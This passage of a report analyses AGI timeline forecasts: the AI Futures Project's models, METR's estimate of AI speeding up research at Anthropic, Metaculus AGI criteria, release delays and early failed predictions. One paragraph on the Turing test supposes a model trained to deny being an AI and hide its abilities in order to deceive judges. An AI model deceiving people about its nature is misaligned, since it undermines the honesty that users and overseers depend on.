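| Present speed-up | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Target | 32 | September 2028 |

The target matters least, because at this rate a speed-up of 20 grows to 32 in less than four months. The doubling time matters more, because doubling it doubles the wait.

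The speed-up is also hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth.

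Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still right. But if the first survey was accurate and the second exaggerated the extra speed threefold, the true speed-up went from 1.25 to 2, and the doubling time was 3.5 months even before the correction for Mythos.

The full model can also use time horizons or AI companies' revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his own inputs.

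### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

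METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader than METR's estimate.

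The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

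Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He notes that one could argue for this view from the public models alone.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration across the industry seemed to come from reasoning models, an advance that could raise the pace even if AI weren't speeding up research. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

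Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. The published index supports the claim that progress has sped up, but the reasons for attributing this to AI were redacted, and a forecast based on the loop depends on those reasons.

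Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public statements had been too cautious. In August it said publicly that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

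### Doubling progress takes much faster researchers

To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration and uses a factor of two to three.

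Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if computing stays fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they need a larger speed-up to keep the same pace. Cotra's final estimate of the labour speed-up needed is about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

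Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses five times as fast, and puts the AI Futures Model's figure at around eight. Anthropic had said it would take a speed-up of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it was then observing.

Much of this disagreement could come from the weight given to labour. If that weight is a quarter instead of a half, progress on algorithms grows with the fourth root of labour, and making it 2.5 times as fast takes 39 times as much labour (2.5⁴). Making staff 12 times as fast would then be too little to explain a doubling of progress. Either labour matters more than that or AI is causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

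Even a speed-up of 5 is well above the 2 that Kokotajlo assumed in August for coding. Using Cotra's 10 in the three-number formula moves the forecast for the automated coder from May 2028 to about April 2027. This estimate is rough because her figure covers all research work, while his covers only coding.

### Why the forecasters moved to 2027

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

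They responded by keeping only the simulations that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median moves later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because most simulations that match only the November figure have AI improving faster than that.

They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid 2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The results agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic.

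All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The second forecast is less reliable because it also depends on the model's rough conversion of ability in AI research into ability in everything else.

The size of the change is open to question. A forecaster might have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4 percent chance, and thought METR would report a doubling 60 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 10 percent if it weren't. After reading the report, she should give the speed-up a 20 percent chance (0.024 ÷ 0.12). To be 80 percent sure, she would have to think the report about 96 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. So the move to 2027 makes sense mainly if the August model was badly wrong. Lifland and his co-authors do treat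 it as wrong, but they haven't established why.

The estimate also depends on whose models are included. With all developers' models, METR gets an acceleration of 1.4. If that figure is right and AI again accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.32. That is just above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's report would hardly have surprised him.

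The 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and his co-authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a pause that delays TED-AI past 2027, the forecast's 35 to 65 percent falls to between 28 and 52 percent.

### Five years later, then five years earlier

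The group has moved its forecast dates a long way, both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured subsequent progress at about 65 to 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

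| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman coder is a slightly harder milestone than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder than either. In three months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2030 to expecting the harder milestone of automated research in 2027.

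The dates moved later mainly because the modelling improved. With Lifland's median inputs, the earlier model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five added years to AI speeding up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, without ideas getting harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. Slower growth in computing and staff added about a year, the need for computing to run experiments added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the last.

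*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) then moved its forecasts earlier because of new data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

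In August, the three forecasters still disagreed widely about how late the automated coder could arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Halstead's equivalent date was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070.

### What could stall the loop

Many objections concern computing. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but that checking whether an idea works still takes chips, power and clean data. Speeding up labour then increases demand for hardware.

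Cotra's calculation and the AI Futures Model already include this limit, so the main disagreement with O'Shei is over how severe it is. If labour and computing have equal weight, researchers working 100 times as fast find better algorithms ten times as fast. If labour has only a quarter of the weight, they find them about three times as fast. Developers can also buy more chips, and Lifland expects them to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year, but this is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

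Even if AI did all AI research, the feedback between better AI and faster research could die out as new ideas became harder to find. The AI Futures Project tests this by letting only research taste improve after full automation, while chips and coding ability stay fixed. With its December 2025 median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

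If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the last, four doublings take 32 months. If each instead takes 30 percent less time, four take 15 months, and the calculation reaches infinity after 20 months, although physical limits would prevent this. The two cases look similar early on, since the second doubling takes about seven months in one and four in the other. Chips would also keep improving and multiplying, so even if each doubling took longer than the last, progress would probably be faster than people could manage alone.

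METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models a slower feedback loop. It uses eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates all research and people always have to do the rest. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so even a few tasks that only people can do would limit the speed-up.

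Even so, the median simulation passes 99 percent automation in late 2032. Strongly diminishing returns delay this to about 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if automation is also slow. The author concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A stall would require something like growth in computing and staff slowing around 2030, with no new designs and nothing else useful to spend resources on. Growth in training compute may well slow by then, but the other conditions would have to hold too.

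Work that is hard to check is a more serious problem for forecasts of AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. AI could therefore greatly speed up the parts of research that are easy to check while people still spend weeks deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

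Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it doesn't settle whether the model's research taste is as good as an expert's in general. He also thinks progress towards an automated coder could stall if people can't rely on an AI's judgment and intentions, since a company that has to review everything its AI does can't go much faster than its reviewers.

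The feedback loop could also run quickly inside an AI company while its effects spread slowly through the economy. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack the records and feedback it needs to learn hospital administration, and if customers are slow to adopt AI, they provide less money for chips. The AI Futures Model leaves out most of these effects, as well as some that would speed up progress, such as AI designing chips and automating the factories that make them.

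These omissions matter most for the time between automating coding and reaching TED-AI. Halstead adjusts for them by making this period last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps that have to happen one after another. He also caps the period at two, five or ten years in most of the other simulations, because he thinks automated chip-making would make a very long delay unlikely.

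## What would count as a public demonstration, and how late it could come

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to take over research inside a company, and outsiders might not hear about that for some time. Users of the platform Metaculus forecast a public event instead. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the median on 5 December 2026 was 29 April 2030.

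### Four tests for one system

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, lists the criteria in full. A single AI system has to be able to do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges ask difficult questions meant to unmask the machine, and everyone can send text, images and audio files.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions, once it has suitable robot hardware.
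3. Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
4. Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer.

The system also has to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress while it builds the car. A company with one program for conversation and an unconnected one for robots would have all the components but would not qualify.

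By March 2026, the question no longer required a minimum score in every subject, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system could score 91 percent in 56 subjects and 34 percent in the last, and still average 90 percent. Few models are that uneven, so the change probably makes little difference.

Today's AI has clearly met the standard for exam questions, since leading models passed 90 percent on MMLU in 2024. It can very probably meet the standard for interview-level programming too. Such problems take a person about an hour, and METR puts the best public models' 50 percent time horizon at up to 27 hours. But scores on APPS itself are scarce because developers now report results on harder tests.

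The Turing test is harder to assess. Two hours of talk at normal speed is about 18,000 words, which fits easily into a modern model's input, so a system could pass without lasting memory. However, a judge could ask for something that AI companies forbid their models to write, and a refusal would show that the speaker is a machine. The model would also have to deny being an AI and hide how fast it works and how much it knows. A company would probably have to train a special version to do this, and would gain little from a model that excels at deceiving people.

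Robots are furthest behind. They still fail at most household tasks, and building a detailed model car requires many successful steps in a row. If the car took 500 steps, a robot that got each step right 99 percent of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would complete it in 0.7 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed 61 percent of the time. But the criteria require only one successful demonstration, which the less reliable robot would achieve after about 150 attempts on average. A robot that could correct its mistakes would need far fewer.

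### Settling the question without a test

A "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system meets the criteria would settle the question without anyone running these tests. So would a majority vote by a committee of Barnett, who wrote the question, and two AI experts he chooses. Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but his remark didn't settle the question, which is still open.

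The official date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities. If the committee decided in 2032 that a system described in a 2030 paper had qualified, the answer would be 2030. A forecaster who expects two years of argument over whether AGI has arrived therefore has no reason to give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute panel, by contrast, had to forecast when most of its members would agree.

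### How the crowd arrives at a date

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast, and that the scoring rewards people for stating what they believe. Forecasters don't trade bets as they would on a prediction market. Metaculus bases the community forecast on the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency.

A simplified example with one year per person shows what the weights do. The weights here are invented.

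| Forecaster's year | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5 | 5 |
| 2030 | 4 | 9 |
| 2034 | 3 | 12 |
| 2040 | 2 | 14 |
| 2060 | 1 | 15 |

The ordinary median is 2034. The weights add up to 15, and their running total passes the halfway point of 7.5 at 2030, which is the weighted median. The weighted median is four years earlier because the people who forecast most recently expect AGI sooner.

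Newcomers can therefore move the median date even if nobody changes their mind. In spring 2022, the median fell by about six years to 2036 after several striking AI papers. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, and people who discussed the drop at the time couldn't tell how much of it was due to the newcomers.

By December 2026, Metaculus users had listed the AI Futures Project's November update among the top factors affecting the question, so the latest Metaculus date is not independent support for that group's forecast.

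### From 2070 to 2030, perhaps

80,000 Hours puts the median at 50 years away "as recently as 2020", which would be about 2070. People who followed the question recorded much earlier dates of 2032 in August 2020, when Barnett opened it, and 2047 in October 2021. In the caption to its graph, 80,000 Hours calls the figure a mean, so very late answers may explain the difference. If so, the often repeated fall from 50 years to five exaggerates how much the typical forecaster's view changed.

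By early 2025 the median was about 2030 or 2031. It then moved later for most of a year before moving much earlier in the second half of 2026. The table also includes the weaker Metaculus question, and the brackets show the range of dates containing the middle half of the probability.

| Snapshot | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) | – |
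| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | October 2027 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
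| 5 December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

Some of the rise in 2025 could simply reflect a year passing without AGI. If a forecaster had given AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving during 2025, she would have to spread that 5 percent over later dates once the year ended, and her new median would be the year that had been her 52.5 percent point. On a curve as spread out as the one from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* in December 2024, this could move the median later by up to a year or so. The later fall of almost three years is in the opposite direction, so it must come from forecasters changing their opinions or from a change in who was forecasting.

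These medians seem to support the claim that somebody will demonstrate an AGI publicly in the early to mid 2030s. The spread supports it less well. Straight lines between the published points give these probabilities:

| Snapshot | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| Between July and October 2026 | 42% | 30% | 28% |

The crowd became much more confident that the announcement would come before 2036, but hardly changed its estimate of the chance that it would come from 2030 to 2035. Probability moved into that period from later years about as fast as it moved out to earlier ones.

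### A weaker question that stayed open

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a less demanding system that needs no robot. The criteria include passing a Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The system must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages. It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

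In 2023 the median forecast for this question was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That date has passed, and in the latest dated snapshot forecasters expected the announcement in September 2027.

AI had by then gone far beyond school mathematics, so the reason can't be a lack of mathematical ability and is more likely to be the conditions. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but developers train on much of the internet and rarely disclose exactly what the data contained. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still not qualify.

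The Turing test has a similar problem. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous". A system can't win a medal if nobody holds the contest. Anthony's question would accept a comparable test, but somebody would have to organise that too.

The question about general AI could stay open for the same reason. A company that had built an AGI would probably prefer to show that it can cure diseases or run a business, rather than pay for a two-hour imitation game and a robot that builds model cars. Barnett's version can't stay open forever in this way because a developer's statement or a committee vote is enough to resolve it, so in practice three people's judgment may well decide the date.

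80,000 Hours thinks Barnett's criteria are too strict in including robotics, and too lax in requiring neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas. A system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 percent chance on the person who runs the market being unwilling to call the system that passes an AGI. That market is tiny and uses play money, but the worry that the criteria are too weak is reasonable, because none of the four tests takes more than a few hours of thinking, and a system that passed might not remember its examiners the next day.

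Kurzweil's wager has a narrower version of the same defect, since a machine could win it by conversation alone. Metaculus dates are best read as forecasts of an impressive public event. A system that can replace professionals in every office job could come later, and one limited to mental work could come earlier.

### Showing a result, opening a model to testers and releasing it

A company can reveal an AI system to the public in stages. It can publish a proof or other work the system produced, let outsiders ask the system their own questions, or release the system to everybody.

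A published result is convincing evidence of the result itself; mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. But the company chose which result to publish, and outsiders don't know how many times the model failed or how much help it had. Even a hundred proofs wouldn't show that the system could do a different kind of work, such as managing a hospital's accounts.

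Independent tests are better evidence of general ability because the testers choose the tasks. A public release lets millions more people use the system, though most of them aren't testing whether it is an AGI.

Several recent cases show how far apart these stages can be.

| Model | What outsiders got first | General release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Invitations to test it, from August 2022 | March 2023, about seven months later |
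| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Its proofs, in July 2025 | OpenAI said it planned no release at that level for several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations, in April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, followed in June |
| Claude Fable 5 | The model itself, on 9 June 2026 | The same day, but it was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July |
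| GPT-6.1 Astra | News in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved it | None, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | The solution, in September 2026 | Still internal when OpenAI published the solution |

In the same month as the competition, OpenAI announced that its olympiad model had reached gold-medal standard, which shows how quickly a result can become public. GPT-5 came out less than three weeks later, but it was a different model, so users still couldn't test the olympiad model.

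Mathematical results came out of closed laboratories even faster in 2026. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, the month after the Navier–Stokes solution. With these results, the public learned what the AI could do before they could use it. An estimate based only on release dates would therefore overstate the delay before a public demonstration.

GPT-4 is the slowest finished case in the table. OpenAI had completed the main part of its training by August 2022, so it too took about seven months to reach the public. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. That model had two versions, released in June and October 2024, and he didn't make clear which he meant. His figures imply a delay of two to five months for the first or six to nine for the second.

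Delays of this length could leave outsiders further behind in 2027 than they did in 2023. If time horizons double every seven months, a model that is seven months old when it reaches the public has half the time horizon of the laboratory's best model. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the laboratory's best model would have a time horizon almost four times as long as the public model's.

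### What makes the wait longer or shorter

Safety testing usually takes less time than one might expect. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside evaluators had before launches. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which was spot-checked. Testers had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. METR got GPT-5 four weeks before launch, and Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Many companies disclose no figure, so the list may not be typical.

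Guidelines in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If developers followed them, outside testing would take about a month, and part of it could overlap with the developers' own tests.

Such short periods make a convincing demonstration of AGI difficult. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Examiners might manage a Turing test in a week, but they couldn't check a system against every office occupation. A serious demonstration may therefore need months of testing after the company is ready to release the model.

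A failed safety test can cause a longer delay. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its successor came out in November, so users waited only about a month longer. If the first AGI failed in the same way, outsiders might never get to test it, and the public demonstration would have to wait until the company had built a safer one. Nobody knows how long that would take, and Astra's quick replacement is little evidence that an AGI could be replaced as quickly.

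*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Government regulation, mostly data protection law, was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

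These regional delays affect customers but hardly change the date of a public demonstration, because everyone else can see the evidence from American users. They were also rare for the best models. The longest was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, and European developers could use the model through their own software from the first day.

American national security policy could matter much more, since it can keep a model from everyone. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it and the restricted version of Mythos. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October,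 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

A 30-day review would barely change a forecast for the 2030s. If an AGI were public for even three days, as Fable 5 was, many people would have tested it before it was withdrawn. The risk is an order that comes before anyone outside has seen the system, particularly if the government treats its existence as a secret.

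Metaculus users think a government project probably won't build the first AGI but could. In the snapshot from the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed an 87 percent chance that the first AGI's developers would be part of a for-profit company and an 11 percent chance that they would be part of a government project. The median forecast on the same page for the launch of a national AGI project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo was February 2028. Only about 100 people had answered each of these questions. The forecasts are consistent if such a project would start too late to build the first AGI, or if the government would mostly support and supervise private companies.

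High running costs would delay wide use of AGI more than they would delay a demonstration. Suppose a company's first AGI costs $5,000 an hour to run, while the accountant it might replace costs $100. Hardly anybody would buy it for accounting, but the company could give independent examiners 1,000 hours for $5 million, a small sum for a leading developer. High costs would also delay the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date, because the panel's cost limit would be $500 an hour in this example.

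A company that has an AGI before its competitors might want to hide it, so that it could use the system to improve its own research without showing rivals which approach works. But it also needs investors, customers and staff, and an announcement would help attract all three. Waiting also becomes riskier if a competitor might announce first.

The published record suggests that developers have usually felt more pressure to announce results than to hold them back. They have revealed impressive results from models they weren't ready to sell, and they have often given outside testers only days. But these companies weren't far ahead of their rivals. A company with a two-year lead would have much less reason to hurry, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect faster research to make such leads possible.

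### Whether months can explain years

The delays in these cases range from almost nothing to about seven months, or nine by the longest reading of Amodei's figures. If a forecaster expects the components by 2030 and the public demonstration in 2033, ordinary release delays explain at most a quarter of that gap of about three years.

A small chance of a very long delay affects the late part of a forecast more than its median. If there is an 85 percent chance that a company waits six months to demonstrate its system publicly, and a 15 percent chance that a government or company keeps the system secret for five years, the median delay is six months but the average is about 14 months (0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 60). A forecaster who takes secrecy seriously might therefore leave her median date almost unchanged and still give a noticeably higher chance to dates well into the 2030s.

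Joining the components could account for more of the gap. Barnett's "unified" rule requires one system to hold a conversation, write programs and control a robot. Different companies might own the best version of each part, and rivals seldom share. But leading developers have tended to match each other's abilities within months, so a company that lacked one part could probably build its own soon. Combining parts has also sometimes been quick, as when a change of setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. However, no one has yet joined lasting memory to a leading model and relied on the combination for years of work. A fault that appears only after six months takes at least six months to find, unless developers can simulate the time.

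Robotics is a better explanation for the delay in forecasts that require it. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was six years and two months later than the median for weakly general AI. By the later 2026 snapshot, the difference had shrunk to three years and two months. A difference between medians isn't an estimate of the delay, and the two questions differ in other ways, but robotics is the most obvious extra requirement in the general AI question.

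A third Metaculus question makes the gap look stranger. Users who were asked how long superintelligence would take to follow a weakly general AI gave a median of 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the announcement of a general AI in the same snapshot, even though a superintelligence should have no trouble with an exam or a Turing test. The same calculation with the forecasts from late October 2025 gives July 2030, almost three years before the general AI median at the time.

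Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the two groups may disagree. But the order makes sense if many forecasters expect software to surpass people before robots are good enough, or before anyone runs the required tests. In that case, the Metaculus date for general AI partly reflects how long forecasters expect to wait for the model-car assembly test.

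The following invented schedule shows how the threshold changes the gap:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The last software component works | January 2030 |
| A company joins the components | October 2030 |
| It lets outsiders test the system | April 2031 |
| The system builds the model car with a robot | January 2033 |

The demonstration comes 15 months after the last component if AGI means mental work alone, or three years after if it includes Barnett's robot test. The robot work happens alongside the other steps, so adding up every delay would give too late a date. If robots were ready by the end of 2030, they would not delay the demonstration at all.

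The last possible cause of delay is disagreement over whether anyone has demonstrated an AGI. It could outlast the other causes, because companies would publish evidence before critics agreed on what counts as enough. In this schedule, one newspaper might date the demonstration to April 2031, when examiners first got access, and another to January 2033. A sceptic who wanted to see the system keep an office job for two years wouldn't accept it until at least April 2033, even if the system could have done the job all along.

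## How predictions made before 2020 turned out

Nobody can check forecasts for the 2030s yet, but many older predictions of human-level AI have passed their deadlines. Of these, critics of current forecasts most often cite a sentence by Herbert Simon, a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, and Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### Three famous failures

Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980.

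Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their "greatest comparative advantage" in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people could keep those jobs even if machines were better at everything, because comparative advantage concerns what each side does relatively best. The quotation is therefore a weaker defense of Simon than it seems, and his claim about what machines would be capable of still failed.

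Simon thought the software was nearly ready. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech he wrote with Allen Newell, in which he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, although some early researchers had believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human thought.

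The missing component was a way to handle problems that nobody had simplified in advance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations but poor at "pattern recognition, judgment, insight, and the like". He expected much smaller electronic components within a decade, but thought tasks like pattern recognition and judgment might need a different type of computer. Simon knew about the gap too. In the 1960 essay (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*), he put flexible, general-purpose problem solving first among the things people still did relatively best.

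In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

The article is unreliable in other ways. It misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach described watching Shakey search several rooms and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky did publish a slower forecast, which was also wrong. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

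In Darrach's account, hardware was nearly ready. Engineers were planning a computer that could store more than a trillion bits, one estimate of the brain's capacity. Language and common sense were missing. Shakey understood about 100 words, and no program could learn by reading a book. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she ate it for lunch.

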